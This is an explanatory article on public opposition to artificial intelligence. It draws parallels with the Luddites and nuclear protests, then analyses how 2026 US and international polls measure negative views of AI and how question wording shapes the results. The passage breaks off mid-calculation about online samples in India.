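# Public opposition to artificial intelligence: its causes, its protest movements and how both are measured

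## What counts as opposition to AI, and what came before it?

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) is the wish to stop, slow or restrict AI. Its target may be the technology as a whole, a particular use of it, or the data centres that run it. Opposition is narrower than concern, since many people worry about AI without wanting it restricted. Opponents have used strikes, lawsuits, street protests and speeches at town council meetings. In the United States, more people view AI negatively than positively, and since 2023 some of its critics have organised.

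People tend to use "opposition to AI" for five different things: worrying about AI, wanting it restricted, refusing to use it, protesting, and winning a change. Ruth, an imaginary bookkeeper in a small Ohio town, worries that software will take her job and wants a law against firing people to replace them with it. She also uses a chatbot most days, because it is quick and her employer expects it. When a company proposes a data center at the edge of town, she speaks against it at a council meeting, but the council approves it. Ruth is worried, wants restrictions and has protested, but she has not refused to use AI or won a change. A pollster would count her as a critic, the chatbot's owner would count her as a customer, and a list of cancelled data centers would not include the one in her town.

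Refusal is the hardest of the five to define. In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology*, the social psychologist Martin Bauer (1995) argued that not buying something counts as resistance only when it is a deliberate boycott, since otherwise we would have to assume people have a duty to consume. He then partly retracted this, saying that if enough people avoid a product for no reason they could name, the effect on the product may be the same as that of a campaign.

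### Terms

*Principled opposition* means rejecting a use of AI as wrong in itself, whatever its results. Someone who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill a person would still object if the machine were accurate. *Outcome-conditional opposition* would weaken if the expected results were better, as Ruth's would if the data center came with a believable promise of lower electricity bills.

A *data center* is a building full of computers that store data and run software, which can include training and running AI models. A *moratorium* is a temporary legal ban, and in disputes over AI it usually means a ban on approving new data centers. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different models from year to year.

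Readers need a few survey terms to understand most of the evidence on opinion. In a *probability sample*, the pollster chooses people at random, for instance by drawing addresses from a list of all households, and can therefore generalise from the sample to the population. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys. People who sign up online may feel differently about technology from people who don't, which could bias a panel's results on AI. A *forced choice* question has no middle answer. An example is "Is AI good or bad for society?" with no option for "neither". *Net support* is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, so a proposal with 30% for, 50% against and 20% unsure has net support of −20. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A person may strongly favour a law on AI but still choose a candidate based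 on the price of groceries.

*Protest event data* are records of individual demonstrations by date, place, issue and, where known, size. Even in a careful count, countries can rank differently by number of protests than by participation. In *Resistance to New Technology* (edited by Bauer, 1995), the sociologist Dieter Rucht reproduced counts of protests against nuclear power between 1975 and 1989. France had 273 protests and West Germany 301, but the French protests drew 11,000 participants per million inhabitants and the German ones 28,000. Switzerland had only 87 protests, but they drew 24,000 participants per million.

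The *radical flank effect* is the effect that a movement's most extreme members have on support for its moderates. It can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public lumps the two groups together.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The movement began in Nottinghamshire and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812. Luddites broke wide knitting frames in the Midlands, gig mills and shearing frames used to finish woollen cloth in Yorkshire, and power looms in Lancashire. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* notes that they also petitioned, demonstrated and wrote to officials, though these methods are less well known.

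Hardly any of this machinery was new. The historian Adrian Randall, in Bauer's volume, notes that parts of Yorkshire had used gig mills on coarse cloth for over a century, and that knitters had worked wide frames for decades. Workers objected when employers started using gig mills on fine cloth and wide frames to make "cut-ups", stockings cut from a wide piece of knitting instead of shaped on the frame, because of what these uses did to their trade. They had reason to object, since by Randall's figures the new machines together displaced three in four of the woollen industry's workers.

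Historians dispute how far machine breakers opposed the machines themselves. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, held that the Midlands Luddites wrecked frames old and new simply to win concessions from employers, a practice he called "collective bargaining by riot". He thought real hostility to machines was surprisingly weak. Randall finds resistance to machinery in many trades and over many decades, wherever a machine threatened a whole craft and the local community already had a habit of protest. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because indiscriminate wrecking and attacks on one hated device both happened, often in different counties. A more recent survey, Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, similarly concludes that machine breakers mostly challenged what machinery did to labour and social relations, and seldom innovation as such.

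Textile workers usually asked the state for regulation. Lancashire spinners proposed taxes on spinning machines in 1780, woollen workers in Leeds wanted taxes to phase in new machinery gradually, and handloom weavers were still campaigning for a tax on power looms in the 1830s. But in 1809, two years before the frame-breaking began, Parliament repealed the old statutes that labour groups had been using to hold back the factories.

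Once the attacks started, the government sent troops. Hobsbawm puts them at 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. Parliament made machine breaking a capital crime, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Randall observes that the Luddites also lost popular support after attackers murdered the mill owner William Horsfall in 1812, which looks like a negative radical flank effect.

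Employers eventually adopted the machines, but later in some places than in others. Yorkshire's cloth finishers delayed the shearing frame until after the Napoleonic Wars, and farmers took years to bring back threshing machines after labourers smashed them in 1830. A ten-year delay was most of what a tradesman in his fifties could hope to gain.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Opponents of nuclear power did much better, at least in some countries. In 1978, 50.4% of Austrian voters chose to keep a finished reactor switched off. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the Swiss voted in 1990 for a ten-year moratorium on new reactors. These votes alone don't show that strong protest stops a technology.

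Rucht tested this by roughly estimating the strength of anti-nuclear protest in sixteen countries on a scale from 0 to 8. He compared the scores with the gap between the nuclear capacity each country had under construction or on order in 1974 and the capacity it was running in 1988. West Germany had the strongest protest and built everything it had planned. France scored 6 and exceeded its plans by 150%. Italy and Norway scored 1 and had no nuclear capacity running in 1988. The correlation across all sixteen countries, calculated from Rucht's figures, is about −0.2, and it disappears without Belgium, which had almost no protest and exceeded its plans by 324%.

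Rucht replies that 1988 was too early to judge. Protest rarely stops a reactor already under construction, but it may stop the next one, and West Germany did drop its plans for expansion. France and Japan remain exceptions. He also argues that critics had an indirect effect by pushing up safety standards, which raised costs and made nuclear power unattractive in some countries. That seems plausible to me, but a similar explanation could be offered for any cancelled project, which is why Bauer insists on detailed case studies before anybody credits a cancellation to protesters.

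Resistance to genetically modified crops has shaped where farmers grow them. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 it has allowed member states to ban growing them, which more than half have done. Farmers in North and South America planted them widely over the same years. Adoption in Africa has been selective. Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of innovation, told Spooner in *When people become innovation's greatest threats* that much of the African opposition came from a feeling of exclusion, because foreign developers had designed the crops without local input.

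### Were the resisters irrational?

Doctors and psychologists have often treated opposition to new technology as a disorder. *Technophobia*, another chapter by Bauer, describes a nineteenth-century diagnosis called siderodromophobia, which covered bad reactions to railways, including frenzy at the sight of a locomotive. Some Americans later described opposition to nuclear reactors as "nuclear phobia". Bauer objects that such labels are not neutral, because they treat disagreement as a symptom. He also criticizes the idea that more information will cure people of their opposition, since the same facts affect people differently.

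The economic historian Joel Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, takes resistance to be mostly rational behaviour by people who stand to lose. Almost any new technology leaves somebody worse off, and the losers will look for a way of deciding that suits them better than the market does. Mokyr writes society's decision rule as

$$G = \alpha G_M + \beta G_D + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,G_V$$

where $G_M$ is the market's verdict, $G_D$ the verdict of some smaller body (a parliament, a court, a panel of experts, even a violent mob) and $G_V$ the result of a popular vote. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can stand for the share of cases that each route settles. In the market people vote with their money, and in a referendum they have one vote each, so a technology can easily win the first and lose the second. On this view the Luddites' petitions and their hammers served the same end, which was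 to take the decision away from the market.

Juma's position is somewhere in between. He told Spooner that people resist the loss of income, identity, worldview or power, and do not oppose things because they are new or out of ignorance. In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, a book that shares its title with Mokyr's paper, Juma (2016) comes close to Mokyr's view when he argues that socioeconomic worries often lie behind stated fears about health or safety. But he also holds that resistance is "driven by perceptions, not actual evidence", and he draws on psychology for support, including loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, as Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2016) notes. That description fits the early fear that mobile phones cause cancer, one of Juma's own examples, but not the Yorkshire cloth finishers, who correctly perceived that the shearing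 frame would abolish their trade.

Bauer focuses on what resistance does rather than whether it is reasonable. He compares it to acute pain, which signals that something is going wrong, draws attention to it and forces a change of course. The comparison works well for concerns about reactor safety but less well for people who want the whole project abandoned, because pain normally helps keep the body alive and these opponents want the project to end.

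In 1995 Bauer ranked resistance to nuclear power as the strongest of the three cases in the book, followed by biotechnology and then information technology. He thought this was partly because each person can choose how much computing to use, while a reactor is either built or not built for everybody who lives near it. He wrote that artificial intelligence seemed to bother mainly intellectuals. In the same volume, Ian Miles and Graham Thomas also rarely found principled resistance to information technology, but said that future AI might be "anathema to some people".

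### Opposition to AI, 2018 to December 2026

- **June 2018:** Google decides not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI, after thousands of employees object.
- **May 2019:** San Francisco bars its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition.
- **August 2020:** The British government drops an algorithm for setting exam grades after students protest.
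- **January 2023:** Three artists sue the makers of AI image generators over the use of their work.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- **May 2023:** Hollywood screenwriters go on strike, with limits on AI among their demands, and the campaign group PauseAI holds its first protest, in Brussels.
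- **October 2025:** Scientists and public figures call for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task.
- **December 2025:** More than 200 environmental and other groups ask the US Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers.
- **Early 2026:** Legislators in New York and several other states propose statewide moratoriums.
- **December 2026:** Data centers are now the main target of organised opposition to AI in the United States.

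## How many Americans view AI negatively, and how much does the wording matter?

In the main probability-sample surveys of 2026, between 39% and 57% of American adults gave a negative answer about AI, and between 9% and 42% gave a positive one. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five of these surveys, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. The size of the gap is much less certain because it depends on the question and the answer options.

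### The five surveys

Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in June whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a May survey, run with Bentley University, that asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people rated AI's likely impact on the United States over the next ten years, also with "equal" as an option.

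Two pollsters offered no middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. In October, Ipsos, polling for ABC News and The Washington Post, asked whether AI is good or bad for society. ABC News reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

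| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative | Middle | Positive | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% | −43 |
| Gallup and Bentley | May 4–11 | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% | −30 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | 39% | 35% | 18% | −21 |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% | not offered | 34% | −21 |
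| ABC News, Post and Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 57% | not offered | 42% | −15 |

Strong feelings are mostly negative too. Ipsos found 17% calling AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% calling it extremely good.

Roser's title is a little too strong, because some questions do produce a different result. In a poll of 1,000 registered voters published in December 2025, 41% said "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" are good for America and 40% said they are bad (Napolitan News Service, 2025). SCIMEP's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), from a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, covers the use of AI in science and technology. In that survey, 45% agreed that this use will make life better for the average person and 35% that it will make life worse. People seem to view a product they know, or AI used in science and technology, more favorably than AI in general.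 Even so, 70% of the Wisconsin respondents expected harmful unintended outcomes.

### Where the middle group goes

Pew's 9% positive and Ipsos's 42% positive look incompatible, but the same public could have produced both. Suppose Pew's respondents had to answer Ipsos's question. Everyone who was more concerned says "bad", everyone who was more excited says "good", and the 37% in the middle must pick a side. To get from 9% to 42%, 33 of those 37 points have to go to "good":

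$$\frac{42-9}{37}=\frac{33}{37}\approx 0.89$$

That is about nine in ten of the middle group. The other 4 points raise "bad" from 52% to 56%, one point below the Ipsos figure.

This calculation illustrates how leaving out a middle answer can affect a poll's results, but the nine in ten is not a reliable estimate. Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life, while Ipsos asked them to judge whether it was good for society. A nurse might feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and still think it good for society because of what it could do for medicine, but the calculation assumes that nobody holds both views. The two surveys also took place more than three months apart. To measure the effect properly, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and offer the middle answer to only half of it.

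Other pairs of results imply quite different splits. Gallup and Quinnipiac University asked more similar questions, since both had people weigh harm against good. Gallup's middle answer drew 52%. To match Quinnipiac's figures, 25 of those points would have to move to "good", 16 to "harm" and 11 to no opinion, so about six in ten of those who pick a side would choose "good".

NBC News asked the same 1,000 registered voters two questions about AI around the start of March, The Washington Times (2026) reported. On a general question, 26% had a favourable view of AI and 46% a negative one, leaving 28% with neither. When asked to compare AI's benefits and costs, 34% said the benefits were greater and 57% said the costs were, leaving 9%. The middle group was 19 points smaller on the second question, while the positive share was 8 points larger and the negative share 11 points larger. If Pew's middle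 group had split in the same proportions, Ipsos would have found about 25% saying "good" and 73% saying "bad". The missing middle answer probably explains part of the gap between Pew's 9% and Ipsos's 42%, and the difference between their questions probably explains much of the rest.

### Other effects of wording

Pollsters can also get very different figures for the share of Americans who are "concerned" about AI, from 47% to 80%, depending on how they ask. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full release of the March poll, has separate questions on concern and excitement. Eighty percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both. Pew Research Center asked people to weigh the two feelings against each other, and 52% were more concerned than excited. YouGov (2026) let people choose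 any number of feelings from a list, and 47% chose "concerned" while 54% chose "cautious".

Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or the person answering. In the October poll for ABC News, respondents said by 57% to 42% that AI is bad for society, but 50% said it is good for them personally and 49% said it is bad. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reported a similar pattern in a Fox News poll, where 50% of voters thought AI was good in day-to-day life and 37% thought it was good for society.

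This doesn't happen every time. When Quinnipiac University asked about people's own day-to-day lives, only 34% expected AI to do more good than harm. Quinnipiac asked what AI *will* do, and people may be more worried about the future than about the AI they already use. The result may instead reflect the survey method, since Quinnipiac uses live telephone interviewers, while Ipsos's panel answers online.

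### The trend since 2021

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) lists the results for each year Pew has asked its question.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | −19 |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | −23 |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | −42 |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | −40 |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | −40 |
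| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | −43 |

In 2021, Pew introduced the question with a short definition, gave recognising speech or pictures as an example, and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". That wording may have brought milder things to mind than "AI" does now. It can't account for the rise in concern, however, because Pew had dropped it by December 2022, when concern was still at 38%. Concern then rose 14 points by August 2023, with the wording unchanged. ChatGPT had come out about two weeks before the December survey, so the rise covers the months in which most Americans first heard of it, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

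Pew's total has hardly changed since 2023, although concern rose among adults under 30 and fell among those aged 50 to 64. Other pollsters found more movement. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share giving the neutral answer fell from 56% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*. Quinnipiac University found that "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. That 11-point rise matches a 4-point fall in "more good" and a 7-point fall in the share with no opinion. Napolitan News Service's net rating fell from +20 in July 2025 to +1 that December.

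Between 2025 and 2026, Gallup and Quinnipiac found that views of AI had clearly worsened, while Pew found almost no change. Many people who were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2025 may have since concluded that it does more harm than good. That would change their answers to Gallup's question but not to Pew's. A pollster could check this by asking the same people both questions every year.

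### How precise are these figures?

A random sample will differ from the population by chance. For a simple random sample, pollsters calculate the usual margin of error as

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share giving an answer and $n$ is the number of people in the sample. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if a pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of them would land within the margin of the true figure. The margin is widest at $p=0.5$, so pollsters normally publish that one.

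The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 people in its summer survey. The formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/1,320), or 2.7 percentage points, but the center published a margin of 3.48 because of weighting. Some groups answer surveys less readily than others, so pollsters count each member of an underrepresented group as more than one person and everyone else as slightly less than one.

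Suppose young adults make up 20% of the population but only 100 of a survey's 1,000 respondents. Each of them has to count double, so the result depends more on a small number of people whose answers could be unusual by chance. The 1,000 interviews are then only as informative as 900 from a simple random sample. Statisticians call the ratio between these two numbers the design effect, and the margin of error grows by its square root. Annenberg's design effect was 1.67, so its 1,320 interviews were about as informative as 790 from a simple random sample, and its margin of error rose from 2.7 to about 3.5 percentage points (2.7 × √1.67).

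Not every pollster adjusts its margin of error for weighting. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, has a margin of ±2.2 points for 2,000 interviews. That is what the simple formula gives without the adjustment. The firm weighted its sample, so the true margin must be wider.

A change between two surveys is subject to the uncertainty of both. The share of people with a negative view in Annenberg's surveys fell from 42% in February and March to 39% in June and July. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so the center could not distinguish the fall from no change. Pew's rise from 50% to 52% between 2025 and 2026 is also small enough to be chance.

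Margins of error account only for random sampling error. Pew's margin is 1.8 points, while the choice of question changed the share of positive answers by more than 30 points.

### Opt-in panels

All five surveys in the table above started from random selection. Roser notes that Quinnipiac called randomly generated telephone numbers and that the other four used panels whose members the pollsters had recruited at random, mostly by post. Roser left out polls from opt-in panels and gave an example of how they can mislead. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% of that age group agreed.

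Some members of opt-in panels answer for small rewards and click through without reading the questions. If one in ten respondents ticks "agree" to everything, an opinion that 3% of people hold will measure as about 13%, more than four times the true share, while one that 63% hold will measure as 67%. Bogus answers therefore most distort findings about rare and startling opinions and may have little effect on findings about common ones.

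YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. YouGov selects its respondents from an opt-in panel to represent American adult citizens. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the figure at 63% in February. The eight-point difference may come partly from the months between the polls or from Pew's "not sure" option, but both polls found that most Americans think AI is advancing too fast.

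### Slowing AI or stopping it

The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28 about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, 8% too slow and about a quarter the right speed. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 19% chose "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Pew's "not sure" option seems to have drawn people almost entirely from answers other than "too quickly", so the share who think AI is developing too fast is one of the results that depends least on wording.

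Questions about the government's role show support for restrictions more clearly than questions about whether AI is developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 74% said the government is not doing enough to regulate AI. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 68% said the government had regulated AI too little and 8% said too much. If opposition includes wanting AI slowed or restricted, most Americans oppose it at least mildly.

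Stopping AI is much less popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a September poll, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, so people can fear serious harm and still want only a fairly moderate response. CBS runs its polls with YouGov, so the warning about opt-in panels applies here, though less strongly because these opinions are common.

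The wording of a question can make either side look stronger. In late 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. Few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose being careful, and voters who wanted rapid development for reasons other than China had no answer that matched their view. Bryson Gillette found just under two-thirds in favour of a pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. This result may overstate support for stopping AI, because people who expect that proof within a year or two can support the pause and also tell CBS, without contradiction, that they only want AI to slow down.

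### Worrying about human survival and expecting the worst

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that 73% of Americans "believe there is a risk" of this.

That must be nearly right in a weak sense, because people are seldom concerned about something they consider impossible. But a parent can be concerned about a child's flight and still expect the plane to land safely. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, and few outcomes are worse than extinction. The question also contains both "could" and "potentially", so people can agree with it even if they think extinction is unlikely.

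Pollsters get much lower numbers when they ask about likelihood. In the October poll for ABC News, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Both figures are less than half of 73%. The share who were "very" concerned, 38%, is closer to these figures, although no one has shown that these are the same people.

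### How much AI matters to voters

Most voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction did not treat it as a leading political issue in The Argument's poll, which ran from May 29 to June 3. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and that about a quarter of all voters thought so but did not name AI as one of their two top issues. That is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Only 6% of all voters put AI in their top two.

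The remaining 2 points make up about 7% of the voters who expected extinction. That figure is rough because of rounding, but it is almost the same as the 6% among all voters. Expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to rank AI as a top issue.

The poll can't establish the claim in Jain's title that these voters "don't care". Voters could list only two issues, so someone who put prices first and health care second might have put AI third. Others may care a great deal about AI but doubt that any politician can do anything about it. Labow notes that in the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

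The low ranking is also consistent with the finding that eight in ten adults call human control of AI extremely or very important, because people can rate every issue on a list as important. Limiting them to two issues forces them to choose, so it measures salience better and is a better guide to how they might vote.

The importance voters give an issue can change faster than their opinion of it. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022, once it had happened. Jain expects something similar if AI starts to cause damage that voters can see in their own lives. One precedent is weak evidence for a forecast, and Jain also says that anyone who claims to know the political consequences is lying.

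## How do views of AI differ between countries?

Americans are more negative about AI than people in almost any other country surveyed. Indians, Chinese and Southeast Asians are usually among the most favourable, and Europeans tend to fall in between, though their views vary widely by country. Most surveys produce roughly this ranking, but their results differ on whether the world as a whole leans for or against AI.

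### Two surveys of 37 countries

Gallup and Pew Research Center each published a survey of 37 countries in September 2026, and the results look contradictory. Gallup, working with Microsoft, asked how people feel about AI. More adults had positive feelings than negative ones in 34 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

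Pew asked more than 50,000 people in 37 countries its usual question about whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) gives medians of 37% more concerned and 41% equally concerned and excited. Each median is the figure for the middle country when Pew ranks all 37, so Sri Lanka counts as much as India. A year earlier, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* gave medians across 25 countries of 34% more concerned, 42% equally both and 16% more excited. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* notes that concern outweighed excitement everywhere except Israel and South Korea.

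On Gallup's measure, 34 of 37 countries leaned towards AI, while on Pew's, 23 of 25 leaned against it. The two pollsters covered different sets of countries, but the difference between their questions probably matters more, as it does in American polls. The United States is near the negative end on both measures.

Pew added countries in 2026, so the rise in its median from 34% to 37% is not good evidence that views of AI are worsening worldwide. Changes within one country are more informative. Pew's summary in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes growing concern "in some places", and *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026) reports that Hungary is one of them.

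### The most and least favourable countries

In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that the lowest figures were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India.

In its annual online AI Monitor survey, Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents said yes, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of Dutch people. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, likewise describes Southeast Asian countries as the most optimistic and North America and Europe as more sceptical. Worldwide, the share seeing more benefits rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while 52% said AI products made them nervous.

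Google, which has an interest in the result, published a survey in which 69% of Indians and Mexicans but only 33% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries how willing they were to trust AI, and found more trust in emerging economies than in advanced ones.

| Survey | What it measured | More favourable | Less favourable |
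|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | More concerned than excited | South Korea 16%, India 19% | United States and Italy, about 50% |
| Ipsos, 2024 | More benefits than drawbacks | China 83% | United States 39%, Netherlands 36% |
| Google | More excited than concerned | India and Mexico 69% | United States 33% |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | Willing to trust AI | Emerging economies 57% | Advanced economies 39% |

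Brazil and South Korea don't fit a simple division between rich and poor countries. Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans in Pew's survey. Yet when the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, Brazil was among the most positive, along with Nigeria, Vietnam and India, according to GZERO Media (2026). South Korea is rich but had the lowest concern in Pew's survey. But roughly seven in ten South Koreans told Pew in 2026 that AI will cost jobs over the next two decades, about the same share as in the United States. People can evidently expect AI to destroy jobs without being mainly concerned about it.

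### Europe and Britain

Within the West, English-speaking countries tend to be the most negative about AI. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covers nine countries and finds people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States consistently more negative than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry. English is an official or main language in all of these except the Netherlands.

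Italy's results are harder to explain, because Italians were as worried about AI as Americans in Pew's survey. YouGov asked about the impact AI has had so far, while Pew asked about its growing use in daily life, so Italians may see little harm yet but still worry about the future. Diego-Rosell also called worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon". That seems premature, because Gallup had no results yet from Germany or France, and two of the three countries it found to be negative about AI were Egypt and Palestine.

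Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, found in spring 2024 that 62% of people in the European Union viewed robots and AI at work positively, though 84% thought their use there needed careful management. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* suggests that Europeans are calmer partly because their countries are not leading the race to build frontier AI and have seen fewer fights over data centers. It also finds that as many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain see AI as harmful, while positive and neutral answers dominate among similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. But Britain isn't leading the race either, so something else must explain British hostility.

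British surveys show strong support for regulating AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, and 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. People can want regulation without opposing AI, since rules may make them more comfortable using it. In the British government's tracker survey of attitudes to data and AI, "scary" has been among the most common words people choose to describe AI.

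### Why are some countries more favourable?

Economic growth may explain some of the differences between countries. People whose incomes have risen along with new technology may expect the next technology to help them too. This would fit India and Vietnam, as well as Pew's finding that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. It doesn't fit South Korea or, in Pew's data, Brazil. Even a correlation with growth would be weak evidence, because there are only a few dozen countries to compare and they also differ in religion, politics and media.

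Trust in government may explain some of the differences between countries. Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI and also the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. But trust doesn't easily explain views in Greece and the United States. Pew Research Center (2025) found that concern about AI was about equally common in both, although 22% of Greeks and 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate it. Pew also found that people who are enthusiastic about AI trust regulators more, so liking AI could lead people to trust the government, rather than the reverse.

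People's trust in a government to regulate AI may also have little to do with AI. In seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, linked China's lead to its growing overall popularity.

Age can't explain why Americans are so negative about AI. Poorer countries have younger populations, and in Pew's 2025 survey older adults were more often concerned. But *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) puts the share of young Americans who are more worried at 55%, slightly above the 52% for all adults. If the United States had India's age structure, its concern would probably not fall at all. Young Indians, Indonesians and Malaysians are also more afraid than their elders that AI will take jobs.

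Tangermann's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports that in 2025 about half of people in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Hearing about AI probably doesn't create concern by itself, so people in poorer countries won't necessarily worry more as they hear more. Within countries, men and highly educated people tend to be both more aware of AI and more excited about it. Japan, Germany and France were also less concerned than the United States. The effect of hearing about AI may depend on what people hear.

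Gallup found that people who use AI often generally trust it more and worry about it less, but in several Western countries use and worry are both high. Diego-Rosell says the survey can't establish whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or whether people who are already comfortable with it use it more.

Diego-Rosell suggests that in Egypt, Palestine and the United States, people who already feel worried or stressed carry that feeling over to AI. Gallup could test this, because its World Poll regularly asks people whether they felt worry or stress the day before. If the gap between countries shrank when Gallup compared equally worried people, general mood would explain part of the gap.

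American pessimism may also be fairly recent. In a ten-country Pew survey reported by Taipei Times (2018), Americans were the least likely to expect automation to cause significant job losses, at 65%. In 2026 they were the third most pessimistic about jobs, at 71%, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The questions and the lists of countries differed, so the six-point rise means little and the change in rank is only weak evidence of a real shift. If there was one, lasting features of American society would not easily explain it.

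### Online samples in poorer countries

Online surveys in poorer countries include too many educated city dwellers. Educated people and heavy internet users tend to be more enthusiastic about AI, so these surveys probably overstate how favourably people there view it.

The size of the error depends on how many people are offline. Suppose half of Indian adults are online and that Google's 69% is right for that half. If $x$ is the share of offline Indians who are more excited than concerned, the share for the whole country is

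$$0.5\times 69\% + 0.5\times x$$

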